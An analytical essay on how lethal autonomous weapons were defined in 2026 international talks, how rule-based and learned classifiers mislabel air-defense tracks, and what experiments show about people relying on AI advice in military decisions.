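The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person operating the system, resulting in loss of life. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the full wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

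This description does not exempt existing air defenses. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that whether a system fits depends on its capability, not its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. Patriot's defensive role therefore doesn't exclude it. In automatic mode, Patriot can select and attack an aircraft with people aboard, so it appears to fit the description even when a person is supervising it. A weapon that can hit only missiles might not fit, because missiles carry no people.

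Setting conditions in advance doesn't take a weapon out of the category either. The United Nations transcript shows that during the talks, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned against treating the choice of a class of targets, such as tanks in general, as if a person had picked the individual targets. The chair agreed with them in the final explanation. An Aegis crew that enters an altitude and speed range and lets the ship fire on whatever matches has chosen only a class of targets.

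The text excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A Patriot in automatic mode fits the text's description, but the same battery in semi-automatic mode would fall outside it if approving the computer's choice counts as determining the target. In that case, the description would not cover the engagement that killed the Tornado's crew.

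Pakistan's delegate stressed that the description does not by itself prohibit the weapons it covers. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) supported requirements for predictability and human control, and a ban on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Nigeria's delegate said that the June draft also called for measures against automation bias. In his 2025 briefing, in den Bosch gave a cap on how many targets a weapon may engage by itself as another example of a possible rule. A cap would limit the damage if an automatic battery kept misidentifying friendly aircraft, but a low cap could also stop the battery halfway through a missile raid.

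Future negotiators could still exempt air defense. The text allows them to include or exclude particular types of system, and Italy had argued for leaving that question to them.

### Decision support at the edge of the text

Software that only recommends targets mostly falls outside the agreed description. France's delegate said that if a person does the targeting instead of the system, existing humanitarian law applies but the new text does not. Chile's delegate made a similar distinction for AI tools that leave a person to identify or engage targets.

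The boundary is less clear when the software sends data to an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the newer wording, "operating together", means much the same, but EJIL: Talk! questions this. Sari argues that if one sensor in a network finds a target, a separate program analyzes it and a third unit fires, the analysis program might now count as part of the weapon. Governments might then have to review its legality as they would a new missile's.

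An officer might approve a language model's draft target list with a single click. If that approval counts as determining the targets, the model falls outside the description, however little the officer was able to check. Bode and Watts's third condition would treat the approval very differently.

### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. They gave the experts a two-year mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should bind them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty.

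Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters as 98, but JURIST describes those states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

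The drafts had moved toward other wording. Robert in den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025, and Britain later preferred "control and human judgment", arguing that people exercise judgment while states put controls on their weapons. Neither phrase specifies how much a person must do. In den Bosch had asked whether "taking the device out of a box" before use would count as human intervention, and answered "Probably not."

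## Rule-based track classification compared with learned classifiers

A person who approves or stops a shot usually starts from a label that software has put on the track. Rule-based and learned classifiers both mislabel aircraft. They differ mostly in how much people can learn about the errors beforehand and how people can fix them afterwards.

### A toy rule for an anti-radiation missile

Patriot's criteria are secret. The Ministry of Defence disclosed only that the computer recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rule below and its numbers are fictional. The rule labels a track as an anti-radiation missile when all four conditions hold.

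| Condition | Toy rule | Attacking missile | Friendly jet going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Above 400 knots | 1,200 knots | 450 knots |
| Descent | Above 1,500 feet per minute | 20,000 feet per minute | 2,500 feet per minute |
| Heading | Within 10 degrees of the radar | 1 degree | 6 degrees |
| IFF | No valid reply | No reply | No reply (dead transponder) |

The jet meets every condition. It is descending to land, and it is flying almost straight at the radar because the battery is near the runway. Only its dead transponder is unusual. The missile is far over the speed and descent limits and the jet is just over them, but the rule gives both the same label, and the crew sees the same symbol.

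An engineer could exclude the jet by raising the minimum speed to 600 knots, but the rule would then miss any slower missile. The British board wanted narrower criteria after the Tornado's loss, but those would work only if the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was right. If Iraq had secretly bought a different missile, they might have missed it. Broad criteria guard against that possibility but put friendly pilots at greater risk.

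Written rules make this trade-off easy to study. An engineer can list the conditions on one page, vary them one at a time, and run every planned return route through the rule to see which routes trigger it. Planners can then move a route or have pilots descend more gently. Commanders can tell crews that a friendly jet with a failed transponder will look like a missile if it descends toward them at more than 400 knots, which gives crews a specific case in which to doubt the symbol. The work grows quickly with the number of conditions, since twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways. Engineers can concentrate on the combinations friendly aircraft are likely to produce.

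### What "known behavior" leaves out

The advantage of written rules over learned classifiers is that a person can read the reason for a label. ARI calls Patriot and Aegis "fully specifiable" in principle, because a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. Most learned classifiers are also repeatable once training has ended, since the same input normally gives the same score.

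Being able to explain a rule-based classifier's errors helps little if nobody explains them to the crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but according to the Ministry of Defence it had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognizing false alarms. After the accident, a senior Royal Air Force source told Flight International that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". That weakness could have been explained to crews in one sentence before the war.

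Engineers also can't tell from the rules what data the radar will feed into them. If interference created the false track in the F/A-18 shootdown, as Hawley believes, the classification software may have applied every rule correctly. In that case, an engineer who checked only the rules would have missed the failure, because it began in the radar.

The Army later taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. According to Hawley, errors persisted in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. "Known behavior" therefore usually covers only the situations that someone thought to examine.

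Later Army doctrine still relies on the computer's classification of a track, so it doesn't protect a jet that the computer misclassifies as a missile. Brookings describes an Army manual that lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode.

### How a learned classifier labels a track

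*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) presents a learned classifier for a task close to Patriot's. It sorts aerial targets into eight types, including fighters, bombers, airliners, helicopters and air-to-air missiles.

Learned classifiers need training data, but real combat tracks are mostly secret, so the researchers simulated 500 flights of each type, each 20 seconds long. They used 70 percent of the flights for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

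The classifier also needs features, which are the measurements it receives. Here they were the target's velocity and acceleration in three directions, its altitude, its turn rate, and how strongly it reflects radar. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its answers fit the labeled examples better. If speed separates missiles from airliners in the examples, the adjusted numbers will reflect that without anyone entering a minimum speed for a missile. They will also reflect any other pattern that happens to improve the fit.

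The trained classifier then gives every type a score for each second of flight. The scores add up to 100 percent, so they look like probabilities. Bhutia and colleagues trained three classifiers of different designs, which were right 74 to 81 percent of the time on the test flights. Accuracy rose to 88 percent when they combined the scores across classifiers and over time.

Someone must choose a threshold, the score at which the software reports a target. A lower threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. Two detectors can balance these errors differently even at the same threshold, as *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) shows. One missed 54 percent of the drones in the test images, but only 3 percent of its reports were false. A smaller version missed 42 percent, and 37 percent of its reports were false. Which is better depends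 on whether a missed drone or a false report would do more harm.

The air-target classifier had the most trouble telling apart target types that fly alike, such as bombers and civilian airliners. A crew in the Vincennes's position would most need help with this kind of distinction. Bhutia and colleagues let the software answer "bomber or airliner" when the evidence doesn't settle which it is. A written rule could also include such an answer, but scores make it easier to see when one is needed.

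The next stage of the same software handles that doubt poorly. It estimates the target's intent from its type and movement. An airliner counts as a low threat, but "bomber or airliner" counts as a medium threat, and under the study's definitions a medium threat that flies toward the aircraft as an attacker would can be "hostile". The software can therefore label an airliner hostile because the classifier couldn't tell it from a bomber.

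### New inputs

Distribution shift can arise in several ways. The most familiar is that the inputs look different.

Bhutia and colleagues limited their simulated airliners to speeds of 75 to 105 meters per second, or roughly 145 to 205 knots. Aegis recorded Iran Air Flight 655 at 385 knots shortly before the missiles hit. A classifier trained on those simulations would have had no examples of an airliner flying that fast. Of the fixed-wing aircraft in the study, only the fighter has a speed range that includes 385 knots. Nobody has run Flight 655's track through this software, so how it would classify the track is unknown, and its 88 percent accuracy would not help predict the result.

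For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a drone to collect more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. They tested ten classifiers on these images, first under conditions like those in training and then with one condition changed.

| Change between training and test | Best accuracy among the ten classifiers |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
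| Radar polarization | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 43.1% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Different side of the vehicle in view | 29.0% |

The classifier that scored 96.4 percent under matching conditions scored 19.5 percent when it moved from open ground to cluttered scenes. In woodland it scored 2.7 percent, about the same as random guessing among 40 types. The harder tests had smaller training sets, which could explain part of the drop. But it scored 85.2 percent in a test with matching conditions, 50 vehicle types and slightly fewer training images than the cluttered-scene test, so most of the drop must have another cause.

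Engineers also can't easily tell beforehand which changes will matter. A new frequency band seems like a bigger change than a new background, but it reduced performance much less. Lenhard and colleagues found a similarly puzzling result with two thermal cameras that had filmed the same drone flights. On a standard detection measure that runs from 0 to 1, a detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.46 on the second camera's images, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on the second camera's images. In the other direction, the detector trained on the second camera's images did almost as well on the first camera's images as the one trained on them.

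Some of the detectors' errors would surprise an operator who assumes the software sees what a person sees. One detector lost a drone that was still visible because the camera had apparently adjusted its contrast. Another mistook aircraft and letters in the on-screen display for drones. The background also made a large difference, with one detector missing 12 percent of drones in sequences over water but 68 percent in urban ones. Even the configuration that missed the fewest drones overall missed more than 40 percent.

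These tests show that a model's accuracy can collapse when only the setting changes. They don't show the best that current AI can do, because they used small models and public data, and the drone detectors processed single images, whereas a fielded system would follow an object across images.

A military case from 2022 followed the same pattern. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage and other imagery, was first trained on images from Afghanistan and the Middle East. According to ARI, it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. Maven has changed a great deal since, so its early recognition performance is a poor guide to the present system.

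### A changed share of hostile tracks

A classifier can also become less trustworthy when the mix of target types changes, even if each type looks exactly as it did in training.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "hostile" to 95 percent of hostile tracks and 2 percent of friendly tracks. The table shows the results for 10,000 tracks as hostile ones become rarer.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Hostile tracks labeled hostile | Friendly tracks labeled hostile | Chance that a "hostile" label is right |
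|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| One in ten | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| One in a hundred | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but the last row has so many friendly tracks that a small error rate produces more false labels than there are real enemies. To bring the figure back to 98 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2 percent of friendly tracks to about 0.02 percent.

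In the 2003 war, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a "hostile" label from this hypothetical classifier would be right only about 1 percent of the time, and so would one from written rules with the same error rates.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a different sensor with the same error rates must also classify the track as hostile, the label in the last row is right 96 percent of the time. But the second check adds almost nothing if both depend on the same dead transponder.

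Another problem with learned classifiers is that their scores depend on the mix of types in the training data. Engineers often train on roughly equal numbers of each type, as Bhutia and colleagues did, because a classifier trained on few missiles may learn little about them. Its scores then reflect a sky in which all types are equally common.

A simple correction exists. Let *x* be the measurements and *y* a possible class, such as hostile or friendly. Let *p(y)* be that class's share of the training data and *q(y)* its share in use. Then

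p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × q(y) / p(y)

Here p_old(y|x) is the classifier's original score for class *y*, and ∝ means "proportional to". The user multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, under which the original score is proportional to how typical the measurements are of the class, multiplied by the class's old share. Multiplying by the ratio replaces the old share with the new one.

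For example, suppose a classifier trained on equal shares of hostile and friendly tracks gives a track a 95 percent hostile score, but only one track in a hundred is actually hostile. The hostile score becomes 0.95 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.019, and the friendly score becomes 0.05 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.099. After rescaling the two scores to sum to 1, the chance that the track is hostile is 16 percent. An original score of 99 percent becomes exactly 50 percent.

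The correction works only if the tracks within each class look as they did in training. If friendly jets now fly faster or enemy missiles fly lower, changing the class shares won't fix the score. The correction also can't handle a type of target that was missing from training, because *p(y)* is then zero and the classifier has no score to correct.

Another requirement is a good estimate of *q(y)*, which is hard to get in air defense because the share of hostile tracks can change within minutes. If a raid begins while the software is still set for one hostile track in a hundred, an incoming missile with an original score of 95 percent will appear on the screen at 16 percent, and the crew might let it through. Whoever sets the assumed share therefore influences which tracks the crew will shoot at, much like whoever chooses the engagement mode.

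### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

The correction also assumes that the original scores were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the classifier was right. For example, nine in ten tracks scored 90 percent hostile would be hostile. An accurate classifier isn't necessarily calibrated, since one that is right 88 percent of the time could give every answer a score of 99 percent.

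A classifier's calibration depends on where people use it as well as on how they built it. In the worked example, the 95 percent score could have been perfectly calibrated for equal shares of friendly and hostile tracks and still be badly wrong where most tracks are friendly. Calibration established on the test range would no longer hold once the mix of traffic changed.

Bhutia and colleagues report accuracy, and Lenhard and colleagues report detection scores and error rates, but neither group tests calibration. This is a significant gap for air defense, where an operator may have little to go on besides the score. Bhutia and colleagues show how combining evidence can create false confidence. When they estimated a target's intent, a standard method of adding up evidence second by second lowered accuracy from 93 to 85 percent. The method kept counting early evidence after the target had changed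 its behavior. Their own version resets when new evidence conflicts strongly with the old, and it kept accuracy at 93 percent.

### Why a score can stay high on unfamiliar input

It would be convenient if a classifier's score dropped whenever it met something new. Often it doesn't, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a classifier uses only speed and has learned from aircraft at around 500 knots and missiles at around 1,500. Training places the boundary at 1,000 knots, where the score for "missile" is 50 percent. The score rises with speed, reaching 95 percent at 1,300 knots. If interference creates a false track at 5,000 knots, the classifier gives it a score of nearly 100 percent because it is so far above the boundary, even though no missile in the training data was anywhere near that fast.

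The score measures only how well one known class fits compared with the other. Since the scores have to add up to 100 percent, an object that looks little like a missile but even less like an aircraft gets a high missile score. Real classifiers use many features and more complicated boundaries, but they can fail in the same way.

Engineers therefore add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the test scores how unlike the training data an input is and rejects the input if the score reaches a threshold. One simple method treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's top score is low. This method would miss the 5,000-knot track, which has a very high top score. Another method, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, would catch it.

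*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one widely used image classifier. The versions had the same design and training images but different training procedures. Across eight sets of unfamiliar images, no method was best for every version, and the best choice depended on the training procedure.

In the experiment, more accurate classifiers were also not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy and detection improved together up to 76 percent accuracy, the level of the standard version. Above that, detection got slightly worse on average as accuracy rose. The decline was weak, so the safer conclusion is that extra accuracy brought no dependable gain. An armed force that retrains a classifier to make it more accurate would have to test its detection of unfamiliar inputs again.

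The hardest inputs are those that closely resemble a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured how often an image classifier accepted examples of unknown classes as known ones. On one dataset, it accepted 16 percent of them overall, but 44 percent of those to which it gave at least 90 percent confidence. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would miss these high-confidence errors. A 385-knot airliner could be a similar case for the simulated air-target classifier, because that speed would be new for an airliner but ordinary for a fighter.

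Radar results look better but need careful reading. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested a classifier on three types of target under several kinds of jamming at once. It accepted 99.75 percent of known targets as known. It scored 90.5 percent at separating known from unknown targets, which means that, given one of each picked at random, it would rank the unknown one as more likely to be unknown about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. But a classifier can accept nearly all known targets by rejecting hardly anything, so a crew would also need to know how many unknown targets it rejects at that same setting, which the 90.5 percent score doesn't show.

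The crew also needs a safe way to respond to a warning that a track is unfamiliar. On a quiet day, they can hold fire and call headquarters, but during a missile raid, holding fire on every unfamiliar track could let a new type of missile through.

### An enemy who adapts

In war, distribution shift happens by chance and also because an opponent causes it on purpose. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a jammer that records slices of a radar's pulse and sends them back. This creates false targets and distorts the range profile, a record of how strongly different parts of an aircraft reflect the radar.

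The researchers used measured profiles of five types of airliner. They trained classifiers on 15 settings, nearly all with jamming, then tested them on new profiles under those settings and six others. Five existing classifiers scored 88 to 95 percent on the training settings and 72 to 82 percent on the new ones. The researchers' own classifier, which also receives a description of the distortion, fell less, from 97 to 89 percent.

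Removing that description and a special training step hardly changed accuracy on familiar settings, at 96 percent, but accuracy on the new settings fell to 82 percent. A buyer who tested only on familiar jamming would have seen almost no difference between a fairly robust classifier and a more fragile one.

The new settings were still variations on one known technique. An enemy could switch to another technique and would choose one that worked, so real losses could be larger. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their air-target classifier doesn't account for deception.

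Written rules are open to deception too. An enemy who learned of the toy rule's 400-knot minimum could attack with something slower, but the defender can find that gap by reading the rule. With a learned classifier, both sides have to search for weak points by experiment, and some of those points look absurd to a person. In ARI's example, tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software report a speed-limit sign. ARI also warns that an enemy could tamper with the training data, introducing errors before anyone uses the system.

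ARI concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognize such attacks when algorithms can't. That is plainly right for a stop sign but much less convincing for air defense, where the operator sees a symbol and a few numbers. Operators who never see the radar profile can't tell that someone has distorted it.

### The case for learning systems

Even so, some signals are too complicated for written rules. The radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. In the jamming study, the best classifier distinguished an Airbus A319 from the very similar A320 more than 89 percent of the time, even under jamming settings new to it. Engineers used to choose the relevant features of a radar profile by hand, which took expert knowledge and much computation, but learned classifiers now find useful features automatically.

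This suggests that a learned classifier could add information that Aegis lacked in 1988, but it doesn't yet show that one would have distinguished Flight 655 from an F-14. Sun and colleagues used measured data only for airliners and simulated the military aircraft, so they did not compare real fighters with real airliners on the same route, which is the comparison that matters most for that accident.

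Scores can also preserve information that a yes-or-no rule discards. The toy rule gives the same label to a missile at 1,200 knots and a jet at 450. A good learned classifier could give the jet a much lower missile score, and the crew could spend their minute on that track instead of the obvious missile. This works only if the score is reasonably well calibrated for the tracks the crew is watching.

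Retraining is another advantage of learned classifiers. After the trouble in Ukraine, Maven's developers added pictures of the new terrain without having to write a description of what a Ukrainian road looks like. Lenhard and colleagues' results support putting effort into data. On one test set, detection scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 depending on the training images, but only from 0.65 to 0.76 depending on the model. More images of a difficult setting don't always solve the problem, though. Scenes with buildings made up 43 percent of the training images for that test set and remained among the hardest.

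A fix made by retraining is also harder to check than a change to a rule. If an engineer raises the toy rule's minimum speed, anyone can see the change and work out which missiles the rule will now miss. Retraining adjusts many internal numbers at once, so a classifier that improves on Ukrainian roads could get worse somewhere else, and only new tests would reveal it. But a readable rule helps little if nobody acts on its known faults, as happened with Patriot before 2003.

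## Experiments on how people rely on AI advice in military decisions

After the 2003 shootdowns, several inquiries concluded that the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. Nobody knows how much that trust mattered, because the Tornado engagement can't be rerun with a more skeptical crew. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can give many people the same task, plant wrong advice and count how many follow it. In the experiments so far, people have accepted wrong advice from AI most readily when they had little means of checking it. The few military groups tested were less deferential than the Patriot inquiries might suggest, but none worked in conditions much like those in a Patriot cabin.

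### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Many researchers call these outcomes automation bias and algorithm aversion, though accepting wrong advice doesn't by itself prove bias.

In most experiments, a person gives an answer, sees the advice, and answers again. The informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first answer, but a simple count of switches mixes good decisions with bad ones. Suppose 100 people correctly call an aircraft friendly, the aid calls it hostile, and 30 of them switch. The over-reliance rate is 30 percent. If another 100 people wrongly call an aircraft friendly, the aid correctly calls it hostile, and 40 refuse to switch, the under-reliance rate is 40 percent.

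Surveys of trust measure attitudes, which may not match behavior. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that researchers measured trust by questionnaires, brain activity, facial expressions and willingness to take advice, with little agreement among them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. Their answers do not show whether they would notice its mistakes.

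### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the official who handled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.) Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden.

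After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. In control rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

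People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The design implies that about half the advice was wrong, in which case it would have contradicted the first answer about half the time. Assuming hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answer in a little under half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. Their main finding is that people with a middling background were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their statistical model puts the chance of switching at 25 percent for this group, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute the middle group's higher rate to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know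 a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

That explanation is plausible, but a fall in switching doesn't by itself show better judgment, because people who ignore all advice also switch less. Better evidence is that, among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, however, so there is little data at the top of the curve.

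Skill at the task mattered about as much as background in AI. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing.

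The experiment's biggest weakness is that most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would give 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is close to guessing to follow a supposedly well-tested adviser, but a trained aircraft spotter who did the same would be setting aside much better judgment.

### Cadets and serving personnel

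In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. After receiving advice, the cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds and the civilians in 23 percent.

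The researchers measured over-reliance only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8 percent of the rounds where the AI was wrong, compared with 18 percent for civilians. West Point's training may explain the gap, but so could the kind of person who goes there. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to so many people.

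The West Point study's other main figure is less sound. The study reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. But its total of 516 cadet rounds matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice would have been right in about half of those rounds, or 258, so the 229 rejections the study counts would be nearly nine in ten. The cadets were good at the task, so in many of these rounds they had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

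In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found even less deference in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They had 81 trainee officers control a simulated remote gun while watching short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The stranger might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some films had on-screen labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees correctly fired or held fire.

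The experiment had 81 people making 12 decisions each, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels might be wrong. Most importantly, the trainees could see the object, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol and some numbers. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence about that crew.

The largest military sample comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially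 if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions against relying on a single study.

That result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. It doesn't show that they can spot a computer's errors, because the experiment compared AI advice with human advice, not right advice with wrong advice. An officer could approve 70 percent of human recommendations and only 60 percent of the AI's, and still approve most of the bad targets the AI recommends.

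### Advice from language models

Unlike an aircraft label, a language model's answer can come with supporting arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

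When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the always-right model did no better, at 38 percent. People trusted the models at first and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate comparison, people followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

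The questions were hard. People in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right, so participants had little knowledge with which to challenge a confident argument. The first experiment used 123 psychology undergraduates, who had nothing at stake. But the finding about feedback matters for air defense, where crews get little feedback. A crew that tracks an aircraft labeled "hostile" and never fires may never learn what it was.

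Experts do better, though not reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. When a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64 percent of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35 percent of the time.

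### When review raises accuracy

A simple model shows what such rates mean for a human check. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as hostile or friendly. Let *a* be the probability that the aid is right, *d* the probability that the reviewer catches an error, and *w* the probability that the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct recommendation. The final decision is right if the aid is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, or if the aid is wrong and the reviewer catches the error:

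P(right) = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

If a reviewer catches 30 percent of an AI aid's errors and overrides 2 percent of its correct recommendations, the results over 1,000 decisions depend heavily on how often the aid is wrong.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct advice overridden | Errors that get through | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 400 | 12 of 600 | 280 | 71% |
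| 90% | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 70 | 91% |
| 99% | 3 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 7 | 97% |

In the last row, the reviewer lowers accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, because there are few errors to catch and many correct recommendations to wrongly overrule. Review raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *aw*, or equivalently when *a* is below *d*/(*d* + *w*), which is about 94 percent for this reviewer.

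The same formula can be applied to the physicians' results. Counts in the paper by Chanda and colleagues imply that the language model alone was right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions. The physicians reached the right answer in 34 percent of the cases where the model was wrong, and a wrong answer in 10 percent of the cases where it was right. Together they were right in 83 percent of the decisions, better than the physicians alone but worse than the model alone.

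*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a larger loss. Its participants used an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Assuming that overriding wrong advice always produced the right answer, their final accuracy was 64 percent, 11 points below the aid's.

These figures are a reason not to treat a human check as a safeguard in itself. In the table's first row, a person reviews every recommendation, and 280 of the aid's 400 errors still get through. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that requiring a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

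But a catapult launch is much the same each time, whereas an air-defense aid may encounter traffic unlike anything in its tests. Removing the reviewer is safe only if the aid stays as accurate in use as it was in testing. If an aid that scored 99 percent in testing falls to 60 percent in a new theater, a force that kept its reviewer gets 71 percent of decisions right, compared with 60 percent for a force that didn't. Both rates are unacceptable, but the reviewer prevents a net 108 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and a sudden run of overrides might alert someone that the aid has stopped working properly.

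Accuracy varied widely within the US Air Force's trials of planning software. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. In a later trial, according to Nellis Air Force Base, 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of plans written by people. The reviewer in the table would improve the results of the 70 percent version and slightly worsen those of the 97 percent version. In practice, that reviewer might catch fewer errors, since subtle errors in AI plans are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct (Breaking Defense, 2025).

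The formula treats *d* and *w* as fixed, but they depend on the aid and the situation. A 2016 review cited in the West Point study found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check a better aid less carefully. The chance of catching an error also depends on the reviewer's information. The Tornado's dead transponder helped mislead both the Patriot's computer and its crew, so the crew's chance of catching that error was probably far below 30 percent.

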